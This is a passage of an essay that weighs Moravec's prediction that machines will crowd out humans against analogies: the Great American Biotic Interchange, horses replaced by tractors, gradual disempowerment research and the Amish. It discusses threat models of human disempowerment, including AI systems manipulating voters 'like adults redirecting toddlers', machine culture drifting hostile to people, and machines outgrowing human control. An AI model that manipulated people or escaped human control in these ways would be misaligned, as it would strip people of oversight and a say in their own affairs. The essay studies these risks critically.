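*Formation of the Isthmus of Panama* (O'Dea and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the geological, fossil and molecular evidence and dated the finished land bridge to about 2.8 million years ago. Some geologists had argued for a date more than ten million years earlier, but new fossils from Mexico support the later date. *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Tseng, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) expanded the Mexican record from 919 entries to 1,724 and combined it with about 4,200 entries from the rest of the two continents. Each entry is one genus (a group of closely related species) at one site. Northern mammals had been gathering in Mexico since about 10 million years ago, but most had no land route south until at least 7 million years ago. A few crossings followed, and the main waves began about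 2.8 million years ago.

Cats, dogs, bears, deer, horses, tapirs, relatives of elephants, the ancestors of llamas, and small rodents went south. The small rodents now number more than 450 species in South America, according to *10-million-year-long Mammal Layover in Mexico Primed the Pump* from the Natural History Museum of Los Angeles County (NHM). Ground sloths, armadillos, porcupines, capybaras, opossums and glyptodonts (armored relatives of armadillos, some weighing over a ton) went north. The first sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, presumably by way of islands.

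South America's native hoofed mammals and large marsupial-like predators have all died out. The glyptodonts and ground sloths lasted until around the end of the last ice age. Tree sloths, armadillos, anteaters and monkeys survive, along with more than a hundred species of marsupial, most of them opossums. One of these, the Virginia opossum, lives across much of the United States.

About 45% of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, according to *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020). A little over half therefore descend from animals that were already there. Genera of southern origin make up 10% of those in North America, or 37% if Central America is included. In Panama, mammals of southern origin rose from 5% of the fauna in early fossils to 57% today. Southern mammals did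 well in the tropics and poorly farther from the equator, so it is hard to call either side superior in general. And if "superior" just means whichever animal survived, Moravec's rule is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### When the southern mammals died out

The imbalance could have arisen because northern mammals crossed more often, split into more new genera after arriving, or started from a larger pool, or because southern mammals died out faster in South America. Carrillo and colleagues tested these possibilities on 19,878 fossil finds, 16,859 of them from North America, using statistical methods that correct for the sparser South American record.

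After the bridge formed, northern and southern genera crossed at about the same rate, an estimated 65% and 60% per million years, a difference well within the margin of error. Immigrants also did not diversify significantly faster in the south than in the north. But between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, native genera died out faster in South America, at a rate of 0.32 per genus per million years, compared with 0.18 in North America. The number of native genera fell by 52% from the previous period in South America and by 25% in North America. The southern decline left fewer animals to go north when the bridge opened.

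The timing is a problem for Moravec, because the bridge existed for only the last 200,000 years or so of that period. Tseng and colleagues also found heavy losses in South America well before the bridge formed, roughly 8 to 7 million years ago and again from about 4 million years ago. Between those losses, the native hoofed mammals, sloths and glyptodonts produced new genera. The fossil dates are too coarse to rule out a fast local wipeout soon after a new rival arrived, but they do rule out one across the whole continent. Carrillo's team still counted 13 genera of native hoofed mammals and 16 of sloths and anteaters from the two and a half million years after the bridge formed.

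### Competition, predation and climate

Ecologists distinguish competition, in which two species use up the same limited resources, from predation, in which one eats the other. Moravec's argument depends on competition. The classic example of competition was the sparassodonts, South America's marsupial-like predators, which included a saber-toothed hunter called *Thylacosmilus*. They disappeared, and northern cats and dogs took over their role.

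However, one species can outcompete another only if the two meet. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of the northern saber-toothed cat *Smilodon* lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the climate overlap was 0.10 with one cat and 0.34 with the other. The cat with the higher score has left no known fossils in Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* lived, so the two probably never met. *Thylacosmilus* also tolerated a narrower range of conditions on three of the four climate measures, which may have made it vulnerable to change. The main comparison used only 28 fossil finds for all three species, so it is weak evidence by itself, but several earlier studies of the sparassodonts also found no signs of competition.

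Predation is a better-supported explanation. Before the interchange, South America had no very effective mammalian predators, so its plant-eaters had not evolved alongside any. Faurby and Svenning (2016), in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals*, reasoned that if predators were the obstacle, the southern mammals that succeeded in the north should be hard to catch. They compared the traits of groups that crossed with those that didn't, allowing for how closely the groups were related. Southern mammals that were large or lived in trees had done better in the north, while the success of northern mammals in the south was not linked to predation risk. The pattern appears only when the analysis includes recently extinct species, because most of the southern mammals that colonized the north died out at the end of the ice age.

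Tseng's team found that the northern mammals in Mexico before the crossing also tended to be large for their groups, so large size may simply help an animal spread over long distances. The advantage of living in trees is harder to explain that way.

Climate is the third possible explanation. About 3.3 million years ago, as the Pampas of Argentina turned cooler and drier, 37% of the mammal genera and 53% of the species there went extinct. The losses appear just above a layer that records a meteorite impact. Pelegrin, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *The Great American Biotic Interchange*, abandoned the idea of competition between northern and southern species and treated changing environments as the main factor. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, gathered 325 records of crossings from 87 studies and found that crossings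 increased as the climate cooled. But the land bridge was rising during the same cooling, and younger rocks generally hold more fossils, so the correlation doesn't establish that climate was the cause. It also concerns why animals moved, not why they died out. The review cites earlier work that links South American extinctions to warm phases, whereas Carrillo's team suspects cooling.

Some researchers still favor competition as an explanation. Xiaoming Wang, a co-author of the 2026 study, told NHM that the teeth and running ability of northern dogs and cats proved too powerful for the native predators. The study is more cautious, suggesting that some southern mammals lacked the flexibility in body size or drought tolerance to survive competition with the immigrants, and that northern mammals had already faced waves of rivals from Asia. In *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said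 the extinctions probably had several causes, including climate, new predators and perhaps diseases that the immigrants brought. He called the story of less competitive southern mammals "oversimplified." His view seems the fairest reading of the evidence, especially since most of the southern fossils come from Argentina and few from the tropics.

### How a weaker species can survive

Even where species do compete, the weaker one doesn't always disappear. A species' niche is the conditions and resources it needs and the way it makes its living. The principle of competitive exclusion holds that two species with identical niches cannot live together indefinitely, because the one that uses the shared resources better will eventually crowd out the other. The principle applies much less strictly to niches that only partly overlap.

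A hypothetical valley can feed 100 animals of species A or 80 of the weaker species B. If both eat exactly the same food, A keeps multiplying until the valley holds 100 animals. B can't sustain its numbers once the valley holds more than 80 animals, so it gradually dies out.

Now suppose that their diets only half overlap, so that each animal eats half as much of the other species' food as one of that species' own members would. In the standard equations for competition, the populations settle at 80 A and 40 B, so B survives as a minority at half the number it would reach alone. The 80 As plus half of the 40 Bs make 100, which is A's limit, and the 40 Bs plus half of the 80 As make 80, which is B's limit. One more A uses up 1% of A's limit but only about 0.6% of B's, and one more B uses up 1.25% of B's limit but only 0.5% of A's. Neither species can push the other out, because each limits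 itself more than it limits the other.

B's survival also depends on how much stronger A is. If the valley could feed 1,000 As, the same 50% overlap would wipe out B, because 1,000 As would use as much of B's food as 500 Bs, and the valley has only enough for 80. B would then survive only if the overlap were below 8%.

### From mammals to machines

Machines don't eat, so their niche overlaps less with the human one than a rival mammal's would. But they need energy, land and materials, and a field covered in solar panels usually grows less food. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec expected automated industry to move to places that people find too hot, dry, poisonous or remote. That would reduce the overlap, and factories in a desert might do people very little harm. But as in the 1,000-animal valley, even a small overlap in energy or land might be too much if machine industry could grow to thousands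 of times the size of the human economy.

However, those equations assume that nobody makes decisions, and the comparison with mammals fails here. People design and own machines and can foresee the problem, whereas sparassodonts had no control over what cats wanted. Moravec proposed using these advantages. Human voters would tax the robot companies and deny robots the vote, engineers would build laws into the companies' software, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that broke the laws. He thought a robot could be made to enjoy serving people.

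All of this works only while people keep control of the machines and can agree on how to use that control. Moravec gave a reason to doubt that people would keep it. He wrote that companies competing for customers would build ever better models of human psychology and steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers." If machines can steer voters that easily, voters are a poor safeguard. People would also have far less time than the southern mammals, which had millions of years and evolved new genera in that time. Humans would have to respond through laws and institutions within years or decades.

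The interchange therefore doesn't support Joy's step as Moravec worded it. Many South American lineages survived contact with the newcomers, some spread north, and many of the losses came before the bridge. At most, the interchange shows that newcomers can contribute to the extinction of long-established animals. The survivors are still limited comfort for humanity, which is a single species. They are groups of species, and a group can lose most of its species and still count as a survivor.

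What humans did later would have been a stronger example for Joy. Faurby and Svenning attribute the loss of most of the southern mammals that had colonized North America to human hunting, although NHM also blames climate change and fires that people set. These losses happened within a few thousand years of people's arrival, the same timescale that Moravec wrongly gave for the effects of the land bridge. The species that died out had survived the interchange and repeated ice ages. Humans were more intelligent than these animals and could threaten them without sharing their niche or wanting them gone.

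## Working horses, and whether humans could afford to live in a machine economy

People bred and fed horses by the million because the animals' work paid for their keep. Once engines did the same work more cheaply, most of the horses disappeared within forty years. Economists have since used the horse to ask what would happen to people who could no longer earn a living, a question also raised by Moravec's prediction that robots would price humans out of food and land. People who can't sell their work have to live on what they own or on what someone gives them.

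### How tractors replaced horses

For most of a century, machines made horses more useful. Railroads carried freight between towns, and horses hauled it to and from the stations. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 25.2 million in 1920, according to census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*, and then collapsed.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Change since previous row |
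|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | |
| 1910 | 24.0 | +12% |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +5% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −45% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −61% |

American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, according to the farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026). By then they had more tractors than horses and mules. Tractors worked faster and cost less, as Csorba (1959) explained in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. A 1943 study in the South found that for some jobs a tractor cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules. Work animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the Southeast, where labor was cheap and few farmers could afford a tractor. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them fewer than ten days a year.

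The number of working horses fell without anyone planning it, as farmers bred fewer foals and sold the animals they no longer needed. In 1940 about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were slaughtered for animal food. By 1956 the figure was 49%, with most of the meat going to dogs and cats. Several million horses still live in the United States, mostly because people enjoy riding them, racing them or having them around. Humans could survive in the same way, in smaller numbers and only as long as someone chose to pay for them, but they would have lost their way of life.

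### What people have that horses lacked

Suppose a horse does plowing worth $300 a year and costs $200 to feed. If a tractor can do the same plowing for $150, no farmer will pay more than that for the horse's work, which no longer covers its feed. The economist Wassily Leontief had this in mind when he compared workers with horses. Cutting a horse's oats is like lowering a worker's wage. According to the newspaper column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), cutting the oats might have delayed the tractor but couldn't have stopped it.

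Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by specializing in what they are least bad at. The principle implies that a person's work will fetch some price, but as the example of working horses shows, that price may not buy enough food to live on.

Leontief also gave the usual reply, that horses might have obtained "the necessary appropriation from Congress" if they had been able to join a party and vote. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT developed the point in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). In passages that DeLong (2015) excerpted in *Must-Read*, they say that people, unlike horses, can own capital and live on the income, and can vote for policies that keep them from becoming economically irrelevant. They add that "humans can revolt," a point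 Brynjolfsson (2017) later put on a slide.

All of this is true today, but owning capital protects only the people who own it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that capital ownership has always been very uneven and has become more so. The poorer half of American households owns only a few percent of household wealth. Those households would depend on votes or the threat of revolt, and both work through a government that has to care what they want.

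### Why land and energy matter most

In the passage by Moravec that Joy quotes, robot companies compete with one another for "matter, energy, and space," and "incidentally" drive prices beyond human reach, without needing to dislike anyone. Similarly, rich newcomers to a small town can drive rents beyond what longtime residents can pay. Moravec wanted voters to tax the robot companies, and he thought the taxes might support people "in high style," perhaps for a long while.

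Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, worked out when machines would push down human wages. In their mildest case, companies can build machines that do anything a worker does, along with as many factories and tools as those machines need. Each worker, human or mechanical, then has as much equipment as before, so human wages need not fall. The human share of total income shrinks toward zero because machines do nearly all the work, but people are no poorer in absolute terms.

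That changes once production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. As more machine workers share the same land, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages fall and landowners collect the gains. Suppose, for illustration, that land always receives 30% of output and labor, human or machine, receives the other 70%. If machines multiply the workforce by a thousand, output and the rent on each acre both rise about 126-fold, while the wage falls by 87%.

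In this illustration, a tax of less than 2% on land rents would compensate human workers, in manufactured goods, for everything they had lost. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that such taxes do no economic damage, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But the payments wouldn't let people go on renting the land they used before, since its rent has risen 126-fold, so they could have plenty of manufactured goods but very little land.

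Korinek's longer-term Malthusian model treats humans and AI systems as two populations competing for resources. Computing gets cheaper at roughly the pace of Moore's law, while the amount of food and housing needed to raise a child has hardly changed. At first the machines mostly use things people have little use for, such as silicon, and people gain from cheap goods. Later the machines compete with people for land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if many couples had fewer children because they couldn't afford the space and education they want for them. Scarcity would affect family life, where most people do much of their loving and depending on others, long before it killed anyone.

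Merging with machines might not help. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if enhancement depends on ability to pay, the richest enhanced people will pull so far ahead that economists could treat them as a separate species. Everyone else would have to compete with these people for land and energy, just as they would with robots.

The model is weakest on how soon scarcity arrives. People use a tiny part of the energy that reaches Earth from the sun. Korinek and Stiglitz say about 0.1%, but the usual estimates of around 19 terawatts used and 173,000 received put it nearer 0.01%. Machines might also find new supplies, as people have done before. Land near other people is harder to replace, and families and congregations need it if they want to live close together.

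### One household's money

A household has $1,000,000 invested at 6% a year and spends $40,000 a year, half of it on land and energy. Its wealth next year is 1.06 times its wealth this year, minus its spending. If its other costs stay flat, its future wealth depends on how fast land and energy prices rise.

| End of year | Land and energy bill, rising 8% a year | Wealth, with that bill | Wealth, if the bill rises 2% a year |
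|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40,000 | $1,159,000 | $1,241,000 |
| 20 | $86,000 | $1,018,000 | $1,611,000 |
| 25 | $127,000 | $638,000 | $1,869,000 |
| 29 | $173,000 | $47,000 | $2,124,000 |
| 30 | $186,000 | Nothing left | $2,196,000 |

If prices rise at 8%, the household's wealth grows for twelve years and is still above the starting million after twenty, but it runs out within the next ten. At 4% the money lasts until the sixtieth year, and at 2% it never runs out. The dividing line is 3%, well below the 6% the investments earn, because the household also has to cover its other costs. With prices rising at 8%, the household would need a return of about 10.5% for its money to last forever.

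Those returns are possible, since an economy that pushed up land prices by 8% a year might also pay investors far more than 6%. The household could also use less energy, move somewhere cheaper, or put its savings into land. Still, the example shows that "people will own capital" is an incomplete answer, because it matters what capital they own as well as how much.

A household with no capital would run short of money much sooner. Suppose it lives on a fixed wage or government payment of $40,000 a year. It is $1,600 short in the second year, and by the eleventh its land and energy bill alone is larger than its income. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a payment that rises with land and energy prices, which would solve the problem but cost whoever paid it more every year.

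A household that owns its land and has enough solar panels for its own energy is barely affected by the price rises. Its other bills stay at $20,000 a year. If it also owns a second plot that initially rents for $20,000 a year, the rent covers those bills in the first year and then doubles about every nine years.

This household could lose its land. Korinek and Stiglitz think people would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could earn more from the land and would offer more for it, and because people may be less patient. They therefore suggest forbidding people to sell such holdings to AI systems and giving them permanent rights to a share of energy, which would create a kind of human "reservation." A tax on the market value of land, which could support everyone else, would also threaten this household, because its bill would rise by 8% a year unless the law exempted its plot.

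The reservation also depends on someone enforcing the deeds. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that if machines became vastly more intelligent than people, people might be no more able to enforce property rights against them than a two-year-old could against adults.

### Why economies and states have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not run without them. As AI takes over human work and judgment, that reason to protect people weakens, and people can lose their influence even if no machine seeks power and no faction stages a coup. Kaczynski's passage on dependence described a similar drift, but Kulveit and colleagues also explain that institutions' reliance on people had held it back.

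Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people want because they need customers. When machines do the work, people lose their wages. If machines also decide what to buy and where to invest, a growing part of the economy can consist of machine-run companies supplying one another, with human wants making up only a small part of demand.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a ruler who mistreats them risks strikes, mutinies and an empty treasury. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies and keeps order with machines has much less to fear. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to an oil state, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and subsidies. But citizens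 there have little say in who governs them, so the corrected comparison fits the worry better, because it shows that a state can keep people comfortable and still give them no power.

Norway also found oil and remained a democracy. It had been one for decades by then, and its institutions were strong enough to decide who would control the money. This supports the token-tax paper's proposal to tax AI use early, before governments stop depending on their citizens.

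### Culture without human carriers

Culture has depended on people more directly than economies or states have. Songs, prayers, jokes and manners last only while people learn them and pass them on, so every culture that lasted had to keep enough people alive and interested to do that. Customs that ruined everyone who followed them tended to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required celibacy and have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. But many cruel customs have lasted for centuries because they harmed some people while others prospered.

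AI could remove that requirement, beginning with what people read, watch and hear. For most of history, writers and singers had to be people, with their own experience of grief or boredom. Machines can now supply songs and stories in any quantity, tailored to each person. People would still have plenty to enjoy, but fewer would earn a living or a reputation by making it. Much of what they learned about other people's feelings would also come from machines that may not have feelings.

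Kulveit and colleagues also expect machines to compete with people as company, which bears most directly on emotional and social life. A machine friend is always available and requires nothing in return, so it may be sensible to prefer one on a given evening. But each person who withdraws leaves others with fewer people to call, which gives them a reason to turn to machines as well. A town could lose its choirs and card games this way without anyone wanting it to.

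Speed is a further problem, because societies learn to resist harmful novelties slowly. Americans took decades to give up cigarettes in large numbers after doctors linked smoking to lung cancer. Software that produces thousands of versions of a message and keeps whichever one holds attention longest could change faster than people learn to resist it. It could harm them without any intention to do so if its measure of success, such as hours of use, differs from what is good for the user.

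The most extreme possibility is a culture that machines pass among themselves. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, warned in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that culture could become an independent replicator and drift in directions hostile to people. AI systems already read one another's output. If they also remember it and act on it, ideas could spread that no person holds. Shakerism suffered from a shortage of human followers, but a doctrine that humanity should make way for machines would no longer need them. Such a culture might still contain love songs and prayers, but human traits would survive in it only if somebody felt the emotions these express.

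In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts the point that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and would no longer have to. But he argues that people would still control demand. If they have most of the money, machines will make what they want. He also expects that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

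Defenders of the paper reply that culture largely decides what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes demand. They are right that tastes aren't fixed, but human owners could still tell their machines what to produce. Davidson's remedy probably works better for harms that neighbors can see, such as a gambler losing his house. They are less likely to notice that someone has stopped making friends, particularly if most people have.

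A more hopeful argument is that people have limited waking hours, and machines may need only a small part of their resources to make material that is nearly as engaging as possible. If so, people who wanted to defend human fellowship could compete with a much richer opponent, as long as the audience was still human and liked what they offered.

### How the three reinforce one another

People who earn less can give less to campaigns and have less leverage in a strike, so governments listen to them less. Governments that depend on AI companies for revenue write laws that suit those companies. With favorable laws and large profits, the companies can pay for more of what people watch and read. People who have grown up taking advice from machines may then see nothing wrong with handing over more decisions to them, and each one increases the companies' profits.

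In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics move the job of protecting people from one institution to another. When he says people will lose their wages, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state may stop looking after people, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. When he says culture may drift, they turn back to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but each relies on an institution that is also weakened as humans become less useful.

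His complaint shows that the answers depend on one another, but it doesn't show that they fail. The same connections can work in people's favor. Voters who still have power can tax AI companies, and the proceeds can pay for schools and newspapers that help people stay informed enough to keep voting that way. Whether these connections help or harm people depends on where things start and how quickly each part changes, and Kulveit and colleagues have no measurements of either. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If they don't, disempowerment could begin from a worse starting point than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

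### Ownership, resistance and the few who keep power

Wiblin put to Duvenaud the objection that if people own all the AI systems, the profits go to people, so it is hard to see how humanity becomes poorer. Davidson adds that people could tax AI earnings at more than 50% even if AI systems were paid for their work. He thinks wealth would tend to become highly concentrated, but among humans. Most people would probably lose out, in his view, while the heads of governments and AI companies would keep their power. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have made AI do what people want, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong aims.

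Defenders of the paper answer that formal owners can lose control of what they own. British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics fairly point out that Parliament fought a civil war against one English king and drove out another, which makes the decline of royal power look more like an open struggle than a drift. The defenders' better argument is that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a person who lives entirely on investments or state payments has nothing to fall back on if they are lost.

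Davidson's concentrated future would still be bad for most of the people in it. It may make little difference to a household without capital whether machines or a few hundred billionaires have stopped needing it. Human feeling and religion would survive among the owners, and perhaps among everyone else if the owners were generous. The rest would outnumber the owners but hold only a minority of the power.

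Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward disaster with almost no opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labor protections softening shocks that American workers would feel in full. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

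This is a serious omission in the paper, but his examples also show the limits of resistance. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers did better because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get them elsewhere. A strike works by withholding something, so it loses power as machines become able to supply the same thing. Revolt faces a similar difficulty if machines do the policing. People's bargaining power is therefore greatest before they become unnecessary, which is a reason to settle ownership and voting rights early. Davidson underrates this in suggesting that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, with more knowledge and help from AI.

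The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) also relies on politics. It says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people. People don't automatically lose their votes when they stop being economically useful. Retired people produce little for the market and are among the most powerful voters in many democracies. But they have working children, and most paid taxes for decades, which gives younger voters reasons to honor their claims. Machines or their owners might not have those reasons.

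Korinek and Stiglitz note that most people find a meaningful life after they retire, which suggests that jobs are not the only source of dignity. They write that in a world without work, people might have to find it in spiritual or cultural values. If some people need work for its own sake, subsidized jobs would serve them better than a payment to stay home. The example of retirees is more encouraging than Kaczynski's picture of people with wholesome hobbies and no purpose, although retirees have usually had a working life to look back on.

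### Pay and jobs so far

American workers receive a smaller share of the country's income than they did 50 years ago. Pay and benefits now make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country.

The decline began in about 1970, long before AI could do office work, and economists have also blamed global trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. A smaller share of a growing economy can still be more money. The figure leaves out income from stocks, rent and pensions, so it measures how much people rely on work for their income, not whether they own the machines.

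Job figures are also hard to interpret. Most Americans of working age still have jobs, and AI creates some work, such as building data centers. Companies that attribute layoffs to AI may be blaming it for cuts they would have made anyway, and layoff counts don't include people whom companies never hired. Jedlička suggests that the real cause of a layoff matters less politically than whom or what the public blames.

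So far AI has not displaced American workers the way the tractor displaced horses. People and AI systems mostly work together, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. But employment figures give little warning of such a change. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose by more than a million between 1910 and 1920, as tractors began to spread.

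## The Amish and the isolated peoples of the Amazon: small societies beside stronger ones

Unlike horses, people can organize, bargain and defend their customs, and some small societies have lived beside much stronger ones for centuries. The Amish, a Christian people of North America who limit their use of technology, are growing fast. Many of the Indigenous groups who live in isolation in the Amazon are in danger of dying out. Neither lives among intelligent machines, so their experience bears on Joy's worry only by analogy. Korinek and Stiglitz came close to this analogy when they called land set aside for humans a "reservation." In both cases the stronger society is also human and can understand what the weaker one stands to lose, but machines may not be able to understand this.

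### How the Amish have grown

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. The Amish are about one in every 900 people in the United States and Canada. Hardly any outsiders join, but couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

The growth depends on both family size and the share of children who stay Amish. If 85% of five children stay, each couple leaves 4.25 Amish adults to replace two, so the population slightly more than doubles in a generation (ignoring early deaths and people who never marry). With families that large, the population would hold steady even if only 40% of children stayed, but with two children per couple it would shrink by 15% a generation even at today's 85%. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years. Last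 year it grew more slowly, by about 2.5%, a rate that would double it in 28 years, though one year's estimate may not mean much.

### How a church decides whether to accept a device

The Amish accept some technologies and forbid others. Each congregation of 20 to 40 households has an Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on matters such as dress and machines. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the Old Order Amish forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, to use electricity from the public grid, or to attend high school.

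The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), describes how these rules change. Often a few members start using a new device, usually for business, and their neighbors talk about it. The bishop may let this go on for months without a ruling. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, a church may also wait to see how the device affects another congregation. Members review the Ordnung twice a year, before communion, and every baptized man and woman has an equal vote, although the bishop largely controls which issues are raised. The church may accept the device, restrict it, or tell those who tried it to stop.

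Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then disconnected them together in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. The church also decided that callers lost the gestures and silences of a face-to-face conversation. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. More recently, Nolt found congregations in three states whose members had decided together to give up their cell phones for cordless phones that can't send texts. Their decision contradicts Kaczynski's assumption that people who come to depend on a machine can't go back.

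Many of the rules protect social life by keeping people in need of one another. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, so he has to ask someone for help, and his family is less likely to scatter every day. Homes have fewer devices than workshops because children grow up at home and the Amish hold worship, weddings and funerals there. The limits also have a spiritual purpose. A bishop told Nolt, "When the horse gets tired, you have to stop," and the Amish see accepting such limits as humility before God.

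Ministers also worry about emotional life. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Lindsay Ems reports that several in one settlement feared that private text messages would lead to affairs and that pornography would undermine intimacy. But she also lists drawbacks of Amish life, including limited medicine, strict gender roles and the shunning of people whom the church expels. Anyone who leaves enters the modern economy with an eighth-grade education, so some of the 85% who stay may not be content.

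### Phones and AI

Phones are harder to control than cars because they are easy to hide. The settlement that Ems visited sent out about 100 construction crews a day, and they needed a way to call home. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone," a landline telephone wired to a cellular transmitter and powered from a car's cigarette lighter. It is bulky on purpose. The crew shares it, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it has no texting or internet. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a related horse-and-buggy church, designed a similarly limited computer, with no internet connection or games. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year, and that some communities banned it because it was too much like an ordinary computer.

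Amish church members often ignore the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their church forbade it. She sees this as healthy flexibility rather than hypocrisy. It could also be how a ban begins to fail, and her interviews don't show which.

Few Amish use AI so far. A local historian estimates that under half of the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, are online and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Most of the pressure to adopt new technology is commercial. Ian Wengerd, who employs about 30 people in metal fabrication, said that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors," as Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. His 19-year-old cousin John uses AI at work but has no access to it at home.

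Even so, some Amish people already use AI. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a partial repost of Erik German's article for New York Magazine, opens with Mary Ellen Wengerd teasing her husband Daniel, a minister, because ChatGPT had helped him write her Valentine. German thought she still sounded touched by it. Another relative, Lewis, whose church bans smartphones, dialed 1-800-CHATGPT on his flip phone to research an excavating machine.

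That call is a new kind of problem for the churches. They have mostly controlled devices by making them bulky, shared or awkward to reach, but these measures don't keep out a machine that talks over an ordinary telephone. The churches might have to make rules about which people or machines a member may talk to, which are much harder to enforce than a rule about owning a car.

### The exemptions the Amish rely on

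American law excuses the Amish from some duties that would break up their communities. Wisconsin fined three fathers $5 each for keeping children of 14 and 15 out of high school, and the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Experts testified that high school would separate children from the community at the age when they learned its work and faith. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed. He wrote, in the opinion excerpted by Teaching American History, that requiring high school would force the Amish either to abandon their beliefs and "be assimilated into society at large" or to move somewhere more tolerant. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the Court should also have asked what the children wanted.

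Burger praised the Amish as "productive and very law-abiding members of society" who refused public welfare. He also wrote that nobody should condemn a way of life just for being different if it does not interfere with other people's rights. But he limited the protection to religion. The Amish would have lost if they had simply rejected modern values, as Henry David Thoreau did when he withdrew to Walden Pond. By that reasoning, people who refused brain implants because they liked being human would have a weaker claim than people who refused for religious reasons.

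Congress has helped the Amish too. Their religion prohibits them from accepting social insurance, so Congress exempted self-employed members from the tax that pays for it, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the US tax agency. In return, they waive all Social Security benefits. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Congress later extended it to employers and workers who share the faith.

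A legislature can also withdraw an exemption. New York had allowed religious objections to school vaccination since 1966, but it repealed that exemption in 2019 after a measles outbreak that mostly affected Orthodox Jewish communities. The state then fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. The schools and parents sued and lost in the Second Circuit. The Supreme Court told that court to reconsider, but it ruled against them again in June 2026 (*Miller v. McDonald*). Preventing measles is a good reason for a law, but the Amish lost a protection more than fifty years old mainly because of events in other communities.

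### Isolated peoples in the Amazon

The campaign group Survival International, in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), counts at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries. About 95% of them live in the Amazon, and Brazil alone has 124. Uncontacted groups know about outsiders and avoid them, often because of past violence. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, lists roughly 114 groups but has confirmed fewer than 30. Because outsiders must not approach these groups, the counts rest on evidence such as footprints, abandoned camps and aerial photographs.

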